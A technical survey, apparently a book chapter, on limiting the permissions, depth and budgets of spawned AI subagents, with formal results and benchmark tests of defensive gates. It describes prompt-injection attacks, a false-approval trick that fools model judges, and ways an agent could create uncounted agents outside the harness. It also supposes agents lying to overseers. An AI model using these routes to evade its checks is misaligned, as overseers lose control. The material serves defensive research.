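A service that checks tokens without consulting a central record may accept one that has been revoked. Birgisson and colleagues describe several remedies: issue tokens that last only seconds, require fresh evidence with each request, consult an outside list, or split the credential so that the holder must keep collecting a missing piece. In Tallam's design, every right expires, so longer jobs need repeated renewals, and a child's copy cannot outlast its parent's. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that depend on regular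 proof that the parent is still running, which limits how long an orphaned agent can continue.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a whole subtree can remove both too much and too little. Suppose two orchestrators share a tester. If the company cancels one orchestrator's job and revokes everything below it, the tester also loses the rights it needs for the other orchestrator's job. A change the tester had already passed to a queue outside the tree may still go through. To stop it, the system must trace the work in progress as well as the agents.

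### When the first grant is too broad

The subset rule limits a child to its parent's grant, but not to what the child's task requires. A harness that copied the orchestrator's full grant to every agent would still obey the rule. The tester would then have the "deploy" permission, and one malicious test file might be enough to get bad code deployed to customers.

Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the effect of a careless first grant. They added one outside web address to the grant's sinks, as someone might do for convenience, and left the monitor unchanged. 30 of the 45 attacks then succeeded. The monitor still enforced the grant correctly, but the grant allowed what the attacker wanted.

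Purpose-bound grants are meant to lower the ceiling on an agent's rights by deriving them from the task. In DelegateGuard, a trusted adapter starts from a workflow template and chooses the labels, operations and sinks the workflow needs. New outside sinks require the user's confirmation or an organizational rule. The stated purpose adds little protection by itself, because an agent can do harm while acting under the right purpose. The protection comes mainly from the short lists of labels and sinks, so it depends on a narrow template and correct labels.

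*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a separate description of the user's intent. Before the session starts, the user or company specifies which resources and kinds of action the task needs and which resources are off limits. Infrastructure outside the model enforces this description, and the agent can't change it. This is stricter than the declared intent in AgentCap, where the model picks a purpose from a list the policy allows.

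Muruaga tested the design on 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one so that the test didn't rely on a model falling for the attack. Checking actions against the declared intent was the main defence against destructive attacks and manipulation. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

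Across all kinds of attack, 18 attacks succeeded. In 14, the harmful action was the same type as one the task required. For example, if the user asks for a calendar entry, the intent must allow calendar entries, and the check cannot distinguish the attacker's entry from the user's. The other four succeeded because the policy had no rule against reading and then deleting. A finer classification of actions would catch more attacks, but somebody would have to write it for each kind of work.

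The restrictions also blocked legitimate work. In separate runs where the model chose its own actions, the share of user tasks it completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval.

Some tasks need access that is hard to predict. A coding agent looking for the cause of a bug may not know which files it will need until it has read several others. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that such an agent obtain a new grant from an independent authority, since its parent cannot give rights it does not have. The first grant can then be narrow, but each approval raises the ceiling on the agent's rights, and the original proof covers only the initial rights.

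## Limits on depth, number and budget

The subset rule limits which rights a tree of agents can hold, but not how many agents can hold them. An orchestrator could start ten thousand coders without exceeding its own grant. Every extra agent costs money and gives malicious text another chance to take effect. Many harnesses therefore also limit how deep the tree can grow, how many agents can run and how much they can spend.

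### Depth and width

A depth cap limits the number of successive spawns below the first agent. With a cap of 1, the orchestrator can start coders but the coders can't start helpers. If each agent can have up to *b* children (with *b* greater than 1) and the cap is *d*, the layers contain up to 1, *b*, *b*² and so on up to *b*^*d* agents. The full tree has

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1)

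agents. With five children each, a cap of 3 allows 156 agents and a cap of 5 allows 3,906, of which 3,125 are in the bottom layer.

Neither limit bounds the number of agents without the other. A depth cap of 1 still permits a million coders if the orchestrator can have any number of children, and a limit of five children per agent permits an endless chain if there is no depth cap. If finished children don't count toward the limit, the orchestrator can start five coders, wait for them to finish and start five more, for as long as the job runs. The tree never has more than 156 agents at once, but the total it can create is unlimited.

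Three current tools show how much the choice of limit matters. The table gives the default limits for OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. The defaults come from each tool's documentation, which for OpenClaw is *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

| Tool | Layers below the first agent | Limit on number |
|---|---|---|
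| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 open agent threads |
| OpenClaw (October 2026) | 5 | 5 active children per agent |
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 3 | 20 running subagents per session |

Claude Code limits the number of subagents running at once across the whole session, whatever the shape of the tree, but it doesn't limit the total number a session can create. OpenClaw's limit applies to each agent separately, so its default settings allow 3,906 agents at once. Users can raise the limit to 20 children per agent, for which the formula gives 3,368,421 agents, although a separate limit on how many children can run at once would also apply. OpenAI advised users to keep Codex's depth at 1 unless they needed more, because a deeper tree can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of spawning. Codex's limit on open threads does not eliminate the extra resource use from those rounds.

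In OpenClaw, the current depth cap determines which agents may spawn, so raising it lets existing agents in the bottom layer create children. DelegateGuard, a monitor by Tran-Truong and colleagues, instead uses the remaining depth recorded in each grant and rejects any delegation from a grant that has reached zero. A parent can therefore give its children different limits, such as a remaining depth of 2 for a coder and 0 for a tester.

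### A finite population

Limiting the total number of agents, files and other objects makes safety decidable, because an algorithm can in principle check every possible access matrix. In practice, a tree of 156 agents has far too many possible matrices to check.

Suppose the tree works on one repository and uses the six rights from the running example: read, write, deploy, spawn, message and stop. Its matrix has 156 rows and 157 columns, or 24,492 cells. Each cell has a yes-or-no entry for each right, which makes 146,952 entries and 2^146,952 possible matrices. That number has more than 44,000 digits, but each matrix fits in about 18 kilobytes. Deciding safety without creation is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every set of rules.

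Some rules make the problem much easier. If no command deletes a right, every useful step after the agents exist adds at least one entry, so no leak needs more than 146,952 such steps. A program can then check for leaks by applying the commands until nothing changes. For rules like SPAWN_WRITER, the earlier proof covers a tree of any size without a search.

If the harness deletes the rows of finished agents, new agents can reuse the space, so replacing agents does not make the matrix infinite. Claude Code, however, can resume a finished subagent with its full history, so the subagent's row must stay in the matrix. The limit of 20 subagents running at once therefore does not limit the number of rows.

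A depth cap alone does not make safety decidable for the general commands of Harrison and colleagues. In their proof, each new subject extends the tape of a Turing machine. The orchestrator could create all the subjects as its own children, and the commands could still link neighbouring ones with the "own" right, so the tape could grow forever even with a depth cap of 1.

In Sandhu's schematic model, by contrast, a depth cap is enough even if agents can have any number of children. The designer can split each type by layer, for example into "coder, layer 1" and "coder, layer 2", and let each type create only types in the next layer. The creation graph then has no cycles, so Sandhu's unfolding ends. This model differs because its rules cannot link siblings into an ever-longer tape.

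### What older certificate systems did about depth

A depth cap does not limit rights. If the orchestrator gives a single coder a full copy of its grant, the coder already holds every right in that grant at depth 1. Further layers would add more holders of the same rights.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes a 1990s debate over whether depth limits were worthwhile in SPKI, a digital certificate format for signed statements that give a right to whoever holds a particular cryptographic key. Some designers wanted no control over further delegation. They argued that a keyholder barred from delegating could still lend out the key or set up a service that signed requests for other people, so a ban would be ineffective and might encourage worse security practices.

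Others wanted a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission could be passed on. Their example was the US Commerce Department authorizing manufacturers to declare cryptographic software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not want them to pass the permission on.

The original design used a number to limit how many levels deep a permission could spread. The group chose a yes-or-no setting instead, because nobody could predict the right depth. A user might always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. Nothing limited the width of the tree either, so a depth limit gave only loose control over the spread.

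The group answered those who wanted no control by assuming that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. A lack of network access might also hinder a signing service. These arguments are weaker for agents because agents exchange messages as part of their work. A harness can keep the coder's credentials where no model can copy them, but a helper can still ask the coder to act on its behalf.

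The group also saw no point in letting someone delegate a permission while forbidding them to use it, because they could create a second key and delegate the permission to it. Similarly, an orchestrator that may grant "deploy" but not use it can spawn a child and tell it to deploy.

X.509, the certificate format that websites use to prove their identity, has both kinds of control. Certification authorities sign these certificates, and one authority can certify another. Microsoft's *Basic constraints* explains that a parent authority may want to control whether a certificate it issues can be used to certify further authorities. A yes-or-no flag marks a certificate as belonging to an authority. According to Mozilla's source file *pkix_pl_basicconstraints.h*, a separate number limits how many intermediate certificates may follow that certificate in a valid chain.

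That count leaves out self-issued certificates, in which the issuer and the recipient have the same name. An authority may use one when it moves to a new key. The exception keeps this change, which is much like the laptop case, from using up a level, but it also makes the rule easier to get wrong. BoringSSL's *crypto/x509* describes a bug in a cryptography library maintained by Google. A self-issued certificate does not count towards the limits set by certificates above it, but its own limit still applies to the certificates below. The library ignored that limit and so could accept a chain that was too long.

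Recent agent designs such as DelegateGuard and AgentCap have returned to numeric limits on delegation depth. Predicting the right depth matters less for agents, because an agent that can't delegate can often do the work itself. In Claude Code, a subagent at the depth limit normally loses the tool for spawning and completes the task alone. A limit that is too low may slow the job without preventing it.

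### Budgets that multiply and budgets that do not

If a harness lets each agent use 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the tree of 156 agents can use 15.6 million tokens and the tree of 3,906 about 390 million. If agents can replace finished children, the total has no limit. Limits on how many agents run at once can multiply in the same way. In OpenClaw, each nested orchestrator gets its own allowance of running children instead of sharing the first agent's.

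When a parent agent lends part of its budget to its children, the total does not grow. Suppose the orchestrator starts with 1,000,000 tokens and lends 300,000 to the coder, which lends 50,000 to a helper. The orchestrator now has 700,000, the coder 250,000 and the helper 50,000, which still adds up to 1,000,000. A spawn moves part of the budget, a call to the model uses some up, and a finished child returns what is left. None of these steps increases the total, so the whole tree can never use more than the first agent received. Eisenach and colleagues proved a budget theorem for their own harness.

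Lending can also limit the number of agents without a separate counter. If every spawn permanently uses at least 2,000 tokens, a budget of 1,000,000 tokens allows at most 500 spawns. This total includes replacements for finished children, which a limit on the number of agents running at once would not cap.

Codex can count the tokens used by all the agents in a run against one shared budget. The developer rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, defined the budget's settings, including separate weights for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it generates. In the example configuration, a token the model reads counts for a tenth as much as one it generates, so a request that reads 50,000 tokens and generates 2,000 would use 7,000 tokens of the budget.

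A later change, described by rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, makes the harness abort an agent's turn if the agent reports usage once the ledger is exhausted. The agents can still overshoot the limit, because the harness receives a response's token usage only after the model has produced it. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, recommends allowing for one full response per running thread. With six threads and responses of up to 20,000 tokens, that is 120,000 tokens. To enforce a strict limit, the harness would have to reserve the maximum possible token usage before each request.

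A shared ledger also lets one runaway agent use up the budget and stop all the others. Lending confines the damage to that agent's share, but it may leave tokens with an agent that doesn't need them while another runs out.

The number of agents is a poor guide to their total usage. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user compared two machines with apparently identical setups. The machine that ran 360 subagents from a long conversation used 2.6 times as much of its usage allowance as the one that ran 352 from a new session. A reply attributed the difference to a default setting that gives each subagent most of its parent's conversation history. This is one user's anecdote, but it makes sense that a subagent uses more if it has to read more.

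### Six ceilings on one session

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* combines a depth cap with five other limits. The infrastructure sets all six when a session starts. Agents cannot negotiate these limits, which can only stay the same or decrease with each delegation.

| Ceiling | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Number of successive delegations |
| Cumulative blast radius | Total potential damage, measured by scores for the resources used |
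| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo, such as some transfers and deletions |
| Sensitivity class | How sensitive the data may be |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining work across different domains |
| Compute cost | Spending on computation |

Depth and sensitivity are thresholds for individual actions, while blast radius, irreversible effects and compute cost are budgets that the agents use up. In one test, for example, the system allowed two transfers and blocked the third.

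Each resource has a blast-radius score from 0 to 1. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to reverse and 20% on how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's examples are a calendar entry (0.14), a shared document (0.40), a customer record (0.72) and a production database (0.88). An agent can reach a resource only if the resource's score fits within the agent's remaining budget.

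The default ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value at each delegation. If the orchestrator starts at 1.0, its child has 0.7, which is just too little to reach the customer record. A grandchild has 0.49 and can still reach the shared document. A great-grandchild has 0.343 and can reach only the calendar entry.

Muruaga proves that no agent can reach a resource that was out of its parent's reach. The proof requires each child to inherit the amount its parent has already used. It compares agents along a single chain and does not address siblings. If five children each have their own budget of 0.7, they have 3.5 between them, more than three times their parent's 1.0. Three layers down, 125 agents with 0.343 each would have almost 43 in total. To limit the total damage, siblings would have to share a budget or borrow from their parent's. None of the six ceilings directly limits the number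 of children, although a shared limit on compute cost would do so indirectly.

Muruaga tested the ceilings together with the design's other checks in 99 simulated chains of two to eight delegations. The system gave the expected result every time, allowing 23 cases and refusing 76. It also blocked 23 of 24 attack variants that Muruaga designed with full knowledge of the system. The attack it missed read data in one session and sent it out in another. The system records past actions separately for each session, and each new session also gets new ceilings.

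The larger tests on public benchmarks mostly concern a different part of the design, a rule that forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. On InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the rule, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. In the AgentDojo test that inserted attacks directly, the success rate for sending out data or money fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of work.

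On the 510 InjecAgent attacks that cause direct harm, the success rate fell only from 100% to 60.4%. The successful attacks needed just one action, which the agent was permitted to take. A budget would not reliably stop them, because a harmful action may use no more of it than a legitimate one. In a comparison on AgentDojo, Progent, an existing system run with hand-written policies, also stopped every attack and completed a similar share of tasks. The benchmarks support the rule on combinations but provide little evidence about how much the six ceilings add.

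### Agents that the harness does not count

A limit on the number of agents restricts only the spawns that the system checks against it. Anthropic's limit of 20 running subagents blocks only those that the model starts with the Agent tool. Resumed subagents and copies of the conversation that a user starts by command count toward the limit, but it does not block them. Agent teams and workflows have their own limits, and the limit of 20 does not apply in sessions that use a mode called ultracode.

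An agent that can run shell commands may be able to create agents without going through the harness. It could start another copy of the agent program as an ordinary process, and that copy would be the first agent in a new tree, with its own depth count and possibly its own budget. The agent could also write a short script that calls a model in a loop and carries out the model's requests. The script would be a new harness, and the original harness would have no record of the agent that the script runs. The sandbox has to prevent agents from being created in these ways.

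A spending limit enforced by the company that serves the model covers some of these cases. Requests from Claude Code's subagents count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. A limit on the whole account would also cover any second copy of the program or script that used the same account, but not a script that used somebody else's account or ran an open model on the agent's own machine.

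## Checking each action instead of predicting the agent

A harness can enforce a depth cap by checking each spawn request and refusing any that would exceed the cap. It does not need to predict whether an agent will ever make such a request, and that prediction is often impossible. Some well-known proofs that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI agents are mainly about prediction, so they leave open how much a harness can enforce.

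Franco and Gershenson use an agent they call a relay to prove that prediction can fail. The relay sends a computer a request to run a program *p* on the user's input. If *p* halts, the relay requests a dangerous program *q* and then stops. The relay is therefore unsafe on exactly the inputs on which *p* halts, and for some programs no algorithm can tell which inputs those are.

Suppose that *q* is a call to the deployment service and that the relay does not hold "deploy". Nobody can predict whether the call will come, but if it does, the harness checks one cell of the access matrix and blocks the call. Similarly, no algorithm can tell whether the Turing machine made of subjects in the 1976 proof will ever leak the right for its final state, but a harness could block any command that would enter that right in the matrix.

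### Programs that hide what they do

Franco and Gershenson model an agent as a fixed policy that repeatedly asks a general-purpose computer to run programs. Like the 1976 proof, theirs reduces from the halting problem by turning any question about whether a program halts into a question about whether a relay is unsafe. The difficulty comes from the programs the computer runs, so it remains even when the policy is very simple and always chooses its next request in a finite time, as a language model does.

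An agent can defeat any particular predictor if it has a copy of that predictor and of its own code, because it can run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction.

Another of their results shows a limit on enforcement: no guardrail can block every dangerous program while letting every harmless one through. This follows from their definition of danger, which includes any program that computes the same function as a known dangerous one, however different its code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function. Checking whether an agent has the right to take an action is much easier, because the harness only needs to know which agent is making the request, which operation it is requesting and what the operation would use.

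A guardrail can still stop every dangerous program if it is allowed to block harmless ones as well. For example, a harness could run only a few reviewed tools. Franco and Gershenson point out that this fails if one of the tools is an interpreter, such as Python, because the agent can then supply the dangerous program as data. Rights can instead be enforced by checking what the program tries to do to the outside world. However well a script disguises its purpose, it has to contact the deployment service to deploy anything, and the service can refuse a caller that lacks the right. This works only if the sandbox blocks every other route.

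Certifying agents before they run also has limits. Franco and Gershenson prove that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent must fail to certify some safe ones. Their example is an agent that keeps checking whether the method has certified it and misbehaves only if it has. A correct method can never certify this agent, so the agent never misbehaves. This limit applies to methods meant for all agents, but a company can still design its own system so that its safety can be proved.

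### Finite agents and exhaustive tests

Real agents have tools that time out, contexts with a maximum length and stored values with a maximum size. Franco and Gershenson show that safety is decidable when all three limits apply and a program can recognize the forbidden requests. A checker simulates the agent until it stops, makes a forbidden request or returns to an earlier context, after which the agent would only repeat itself.

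If the context holds up to *L* values, each no larger than *B*, the simulation needs at most (*B* + 3)^*L* rounds. For ten values of at most 9, the limit is 12^10, or about 62 billion rounds, and a real language model's context is far longer.

Reading the agent's code or weights doesn't avoid the problem in the worst case. Franco and Gershenson prove that predicting whether an agent will make a dangerous request is PSPACE-complete, by reducing from any problem a Turing machine can solve with memory polynomial in the input's length. In their reduction, the agent writes out the machine's successive states in its context, one symbol at a time, and makes a dangerous request if the machine accepts its input.

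Removing any one of the three limits makes safety undecidable again. With an unlimited context, for instance, an agent can use the context's length as a counter. It can then simulate another program, running one more step each time the context grows, and misbehave if that program halts.

Testing has a similar worst case. A tester who can only observe the agent's responses must examine at least (*B* + 1)^*L* + *L* − 1 contexts to be sure of the right answer for every possible agent. With the same numbers, that is just over 10 billion contexts. If the tester skips one context that the agent would reach, the agent might misbehave only there.

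None of this makes enforcement harder. A harness that checks rights looks up one record for each request, however long the agent's context is. It also works without establishing whether the agent is safe on its own, which is useful because agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as Franco and Gershenson prove.

### Shutdown and descendants

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigible agents, which let people correct them and shut them down. The proposed agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi derives a limit on the probability that the agent violates the safety goals. This limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five goals and how well it plans.

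An attacker might replace those goals, so Nayebi also proves that no checker can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof again reduces from the halting problem, by constructing for any program an agent that does something catastrophic if the program halts and otherwise stays idle. The problem remains undecidable even if the agents and the checker can both consult the records of an oversight method such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge.

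This proof doesn't affect the enforcement of rights either. If the catastrophic act is an unauthorized deployment, the harness can refuse it. But corrigibility covers more than rights. An agent could lie to its overseer using only its permitted message tool, and a permission check would not detect the lie.

Nayebi claims that checking becomes fast if it covers only a limited number of steps. The checker in the proof runs the agent many times, adds random noise to the results to protect privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated share of bad runs is below one quarter. But the definition of "safe" requires the probability of a bad run to be exactly zero. An agent that misbehaves in one run in ten would usually pass, so the proof does not support the claim.

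A fast and exact way to calculate an agent's chance of misbehaving would give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP, which nobody has found. An agent could flip coins to choose a possible solution to an NP-complete problem and misbehave only if the solution is correct. Its chance of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the problem has no solution, so calculating that chance would determine whether a solution exists.

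Over a limited number of steps, an exact check is still possible in principle if each step has finitely many outcomes, because a program could go through every possible run. Sampling runs is more practical, but it can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, with some level of confidence. For example, about 3,000 independent runs with no violations and no added noise would rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. That result would apply only to the tested conditions and number of steps.

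Nayebi explicitly models spawning as starting a new process from any code, weights or prompt. All descendants of a corrigible agent must also be corrigible. The main theorem ensures this by defining the spawn action so that each child inherits its parent's values.

This resembles the subset rule for grants, but it is much harder to enforce. A harness can compare two lists of rights and confirm that a child uses the same model file and system prompt as its parent. But if the child uses a different model, the harness would have to determine whether the two models have the same values, which is a question about behaviour that no general algorithm can answer.

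### Which rules a gate can enforce

Monitors that check each action also have limits. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calls such a monitor a gate. Before each action, the gate examines the request and the actions already carried out, then allows the request, blocks it or substitutes another action. Ray requires that the actions the gate lets through never break the rule it enforces, and that the gate never interfere with an agent whose requests all comply.

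Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions only if every violation of the rule becomes certain after a finite sequence of actions. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, though "safety" means something different in access control. The gate must also have enough memory to recognize the sequences that still comply. If both requirements hold, the gate can enforce the rule by tracking the history and blocking any action that would turn a compliant sequence into a violation.

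The gate can't enforce other rules, such as a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When an agent asks to pay, the gate has to allow it, because the agent may go on to confirm the payment. If the agent never does, it breaks the rule without taking any action that the gate should have blocked. A monitor could enforce the rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide at once, and nobody can undo the payment afterwards. A company could instead require confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce.

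| Rule | When a violation becomes certain | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No agent below the orchestrator ever receives "deploy" | At the grant | Yes |
| The tree never creates more than 500 agents | At the 501st spawn | Yes |
| No agent sends anything after the user revokes access | At the next message | Yes |
| Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation | At no particular action | No |
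| No email sends personal data to an unapproved recipient | At the email | Only if something can reliably recognize personal data |

The root ceiling, depth caps and spending limits are safety properties, so a gate can enforce them if every grant, spawn and expense passes through it. A rule that every child must eventually finish is not a safety property, but a harness can replace it with a time limit, at the risk of stopping a child that was about to finish.

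### Rules that are easy to enforce but hard to analyse

A company may want to know in advance whether its rules will ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules that can raise two counters, lower them and test whether they are zero. The proof reduces from the halting problem for Minsky machines, which have only two counters but can carry out any computation. The rules simulate the machine and forbid the action that would make it halt.

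A gate can easily enforce these rules because each request requires only a simple update. But the company can't always find out whether a rule has a mistake that prevents it from ever taking effect.

Ray also describes a more limited language that an algorithm can analyse in PSPACE. Its counters can only go up, and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. The language can still express many common rules, including a limit on payments to each recipient, a daily quota (given a trusted clock) and a ban on sending anything after access is revoked.

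Two simplifications make the analysis possible. If the limit is 1,000 dollars, every total above 1,000 has the same effect, so the algorithm can treat them all as one value. If the same limit applies separately to every recipient, the algorithm needs to examine only one, even if the agent may pay millions of recipients.

Budgets that agents lend and return can't be expressed in this language, because balances go down as well as up. But if the team and the total budget are fixed, each balance has only finitely many possible values, so an algorithm can still analyse the rules.

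### Events that the harness cannot refuse

A harness can refuse an agent's request, but it cannot prevent a failed test or an incident that makes a company freeze all its releases. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) design a supervisor that accounts for such events. They describe the state of a job with a Petri net, a diagram in which marks move between places. Each action requires certain marks, and it removes some marks and adds others when carried out.

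For example, each deployment uses up one approval, so there can never be more deployments than approvals, whatever the agent reads or requests. If the harness instead recorded only that the release was "approved", malicious text might lead the agent to deploy several times on one approval.

The harness carries out a request only if it corresponds to an action in the net, its arguments are acceptable, the required marks are present, and the supervisor permits the action. To construct the supervisor, an algorithm starts with every reachable state that the designer has not forbidden. It repeatedly removes any state from which an uncontrollable event could lead to a forbidden or removed state, and any state from which the job could no longer finish, until there are none left to remove. The supervisor permits only requests that lead to one of the remaining states. No other supervisor can permit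 more while staying safe and always leaving a way to finish.

Gu and Zhu applied the method to an agent that releases software and must never publish a release during a freeze. In one version, a rollout finished automatically once it had started. If an incident led to a freeze during the rollout, nothing could stop the release from going live, so a safe supervisor could never let a rollout start. Gu and Zhu fixed this by adding a separate publishing step that the supervisor could refuse. The net for the corrected version has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor has to avoid only two of them.

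The same reasoning applies to spawning. If a child will run where the harness can't check its actions or stop it, the harness has to prevent any harm by refusing the spawn or giving the child less authority.

The proof that the real system is safe depends on four assumptions. Gu and Zhu give examples of how each can fail:

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The net starts in the correct state | It contains an approval that no human gave |
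| Every real step matches the corresponding step in the net | The harness mistakes deleting the production database for deleting the staging one |
| The forbidden states include everything unsafe | The designer forgot to forbid a credential leak |
| Every consequential action and outside event goes through the harness | The agent calls the deployment service from a shell, or nobody reports an incident |

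Even when all four assumptions hold, the supervisor does not judge the content of an action, so it may allow an agent to deploy a patch with a backdoor if a human approved it. Data can also leave through permitted actions or channels the harness does not observe.

Gu and Zhu simulated the release process with a script in place of the language model. The script followed the correct steps, except that it sometimes asked to deploy immediately, as if following instructions in malicious text, and sometimes tried to take a legitimate step too early. They ran 10,000 episodes at each attack rate, up to 50%. The harness allowed no unauthorized deployments and completed every task, but it refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature requests per episode.

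A simulated classifier that blocked only malicious requests let through an unauthorized deployment in about 15% of episodes even without attacks, because the script sometimes requested deployment before getting approval. The harness's perfect record follows from its design, which requires an approval mark for deployment. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how well the harness would work with a real model, which might stop trying after a refusal.

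### The cost of refusals

Enforcement becomes less reliable when the gate has to judge content. Ray tested gates that used language models as judges on AgentDojo, with 949 episodes for each setting. Both gates left the agent with fewer successful attacks and fewer completed tasks, though the differences were small for the more lenient one:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
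|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The lenient gate's effect on attacks could easily have been due to chance. The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do.

Blocking can also change an agent's later behaviour. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but five succeeded only with it. A company can't find these new successes by counting how many recorded attacks a judge would have blocked, so it has to test the gate and the agent together.

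An attacker can also target the judge. Ray added a short false statement that an administrator had already approved the request. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. A check for a recorded approval would not be vulnerable to this attack.

Even an error-free gate can waste a lot of effort, because an agent may keep repeating a refused request. Gu and Zhu illustrate this with an agent that can either finish a task directly or take a detour. Suppose it chooses the detour half the time and, once there, requests a forbidden action 99% of the time. The most permissive supervisor allows the detour, which is harmless in itself, and the agent needs an average of 51 model calls to finish. A stricter supervisor that refuses the detour reduces the average to 2.

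Gu and Zhu's method finds the supervisor that causes the least delay, given an estimate of how often the agent will make each request. In the release example, the agent sometimes asked to deploy after running the tests but before running the security scan. When it did so 98% of the time, requiring the scan to come first reduced the extra refusals from about 24 to about 1. The estimate requires some prediction of the agent's behaviour, but a poor estimate can only waste calls. It cannot allow a forbidden action, because the method only removes options from a supervisor that is already safe.

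## How running systems keep or break the bound

A proof about permissions protects a running system only if the system's code follows the rules in the proof. Gu and Zhu had to assume that every real step of their release process matched a step in their model. Eisenach and colleagues narrowed this gap in L3M, their harness at Amazon, by writing it in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker. Their theorems are about checks in the code that L3M runs, so if a programmer changes a check and its theorem fails, L3M does not build.

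### A spawn in L3M

L3M keeps each agent's work, mail and permissions in a shared repository managed by Git, a version-control system. Git stores data under names called refs, and every agent has its own refs. Another ref holds a ledger of the existing agents, their parents and the grants they have received. Only the harness, a human or an agent with a special right called "wild" can write to the ledger.

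Suppose the orchestrator asks for a coder that may write to one branch and make up to 30 model calls. The harness reads the orchestrator's grant from the ledger, so nothing in the orchestrator's conversation can affect the result. The harness refuses the request if any part of the requested grant is wider than the orchestrator's, or if the orchestrator has fewer than 30 calls left. Otherwise, it records the coder and lends it the 30 calls.

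The right to spawn has three levels. An agent at the lowest level cannot spawn. An agent at the middle level can, but its children end when the call that started them returns, so it can't leave anything running. Only the top level allows children that continue on their own.

When the coder starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access the coder was granted, such as a set of directories or a list of network hosts. A tool needs the matching token to do anything outside the program, and L3M offers the model only the tools that the coder's tokens cover. Without a network token, the coder has no tool for fetching web pages, or for uploading the code if a malicious file contains instructions to do so.

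Agents can also write new tools for themselves as small Lean programs. A program's type lists the kinds of access it needs, and L3M rejects any program that uses a kind it did not declare. An accepted program runs with the tokens its author already holds. It may spawn children, but only through the same check as before.

### The root ceiling and its exceptions

The plain root ceiling, under which every descendant's grant lies within the first agent's, is false in L3M even for the first agent's own children. Every agent can use its own refs, such as its working branches, but its stored grant does not list them. A child receives access to its parent's refs, and the child's grant does list that access, so it contains an entry that the parent's grant lacks, even though the parent already had the access. Eisenach and colleagues disproved the plain version with a concrete counterexample and then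 proved a corrected one.

Write own(*a*) for agent *a*'s own refs and the mail permissions that come with its place in the tree. For a chain of agents from *a*₀, the first, down to *a*ₙ, the corrected theorem is roughly

G(*a*ₙ) ⊆ G(*a*₀) ∪ own(*a*₀) ∪ own(*a*₁) ∪ … ∪ own(*a*ₙ₋₁).

The coder's helper can therefore receive access to the coder's branches, which did not exist when the human wrote the first grant, but it can never receive "deploy" if the orchestrator lacked it. The theorem covers every ledger that the agents' own requests can produce, through later grants as well as spawns.

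The theorem limits a descendant to the first agent's grant, but not to the grants of the agents in between, because L3M checks a later grant only against the rights of the agent that issues it. The orchestrator can therefore give the tester's helper a right that the tester lacks, unless the company adds a rule such as Tallam's check against everyone in the chain.

Humans are exempt from the comparison, so the theorem stops applying once a human widens a grant during a job. The theorem also assumes that nobody gave an agent the "wild" right. An agent with that right can run a shell outside the sandbox and could use it to edit the ledger.

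The budget theorem covers only one batch of loans. For that batch, the children's limits plus whatever the parent has left never exceed the parent's original limit. Eisenach and colleagues have not yet proved this for a whole run, in which agents make further loans and return old ones.

### What the proofs rest on

The table shows which parts of L3M's security depend on proof and which depend on something else.

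| Basis | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | A child's grant at the spawn lies within its parent's. No agent grants rights to itself. A narrower grant never produces a token that a wider one would not. |
| Checks during the build | Only the module that defines a token can create one. Only a short list of modules can touch the operating system. |
| Trust | The Lean kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git and three other programs, a bundle of security certificates, the model provider's interface, the ledger and settings, and the human who writes the first grant |

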